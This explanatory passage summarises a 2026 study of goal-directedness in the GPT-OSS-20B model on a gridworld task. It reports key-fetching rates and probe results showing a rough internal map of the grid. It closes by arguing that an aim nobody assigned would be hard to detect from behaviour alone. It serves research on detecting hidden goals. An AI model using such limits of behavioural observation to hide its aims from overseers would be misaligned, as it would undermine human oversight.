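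In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid, and studied its behaviour and internal activity. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

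This behaviour fits an agent that slightly favours keys for their own sake, or one whose only aim is to reach the goal but which wrongly expects to need a key. Even if the agent reaches the goal every time in the locked-door test, that does not distinguish the two explanations, because both kinds of agent would fetch the key there.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Some apparent mistakes may therefore be sensible moves based on a wrong map, and an observer could not tell this from the moves alone. But the researchers had assigned the goal themselves and knew what to look for. Finding an aim that nobody assigned would be harder, because the observer would first have to work out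 which internal signals represent aims.
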